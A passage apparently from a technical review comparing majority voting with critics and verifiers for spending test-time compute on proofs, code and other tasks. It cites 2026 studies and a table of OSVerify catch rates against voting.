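Voting works if a program can tell which answers are the same. This is hard with proofs and essays, because two good ones may have hardly a sentence in common. Zhang and colleagues left programming out of their voting tests for this reason. For news summaries, Choi and colleagues could only compare the best agent's score in each round, and it barely changed.

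*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) adapts majority voting to competitive programming by using test inputs to compare programs by what they do, a method called functional majority voting. Web applications and long proofs have no such simple test, so spending more compute on further attempts requires some other way to choose among them. The fair baseline for these tasks therefore already includes a critic, and the open question is how to divide the budget between attempts and criticism.

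Voting also does badly when right answers are a minority of the samples. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), voting chose correctly at least 99% of the time when most samples were right. When right answers were a minority, it did so 38.8% of the time on Countdown, a number puzzle similar to the Game of 24, and 19.3% on GSM8K. A trained verifier cut the overall rate of wrong choices on Countdown from 24.7% to 3.1% but made little difference on GSM8K. Like self-correction, the verifier helped more where answers are easy to check.

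A critic that accepts some wrong answers limits how much extra attempts can help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that if a critic accepts a share f of wrong answers, those mistakes lower the success rate over N attempts by at most N·f. With f = 0.01 and five attempts, that is at most five percentage points. With many attempts, the loss grows until it reaches a ceiling. Asking the critic repeatedly and taking the majority verdict helps only with answers it judges correctly more than half the time.

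### Critics that faced an equal budget

The best result for separation at equal token counts comes from judging proofs, where researchers can put the critic's verdicts to a vote, though not the proofs themselves. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes possible errors and another checks whether they are real. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that gpt-oss-120b caught while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

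| Proof set | Vote among 16 verdicts | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| First Proof problems | 35.9% | 58.0% |

OSVerify beat voting at every matched token budget. Both had the same limit on false rejections, so a stricter threshold can't explain the gain. But the separation here is between two parts of the criticism, so the comparison doesn't show whether the critic needs to be separate from the proof's author.

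Other results are less clear. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a verifier from another model beat voting by 7.9 points on one set of questions about videos, but the two methods may not have used equal compute. The paper also warns that a verifier may win by solving the question itself rather than by judging the candidate answers. With the same number of calls, Song's mixed pair of reviewers beat two reviews by Claude but did not clearly beat two by the stronger model. Aletheia outperformed Deep Think with about half the compute, but on problems that Aletheia had already solved.

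*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares agents working in teams with agents working independently, using the same number of agents and the same running time. Software scores every solution to its tasks, so its results are about sharing notes rather than criticism.

Several of the systems that builders cite have not been compared with a baseline given the same compute. Mei and colleagues didn't control for the compute that *Opera*'s critic used. DeepSeekMath-V2 ran 4,096 checks on each contest problem before its first revision, and its scores alone don't show whether fewer checks and more proofs would have done as well. Anthropic's full system for building applications cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent it outperformed. For the same money, the single agent could have built about 20 games, but a person or a critic would have had to find one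 that worked.
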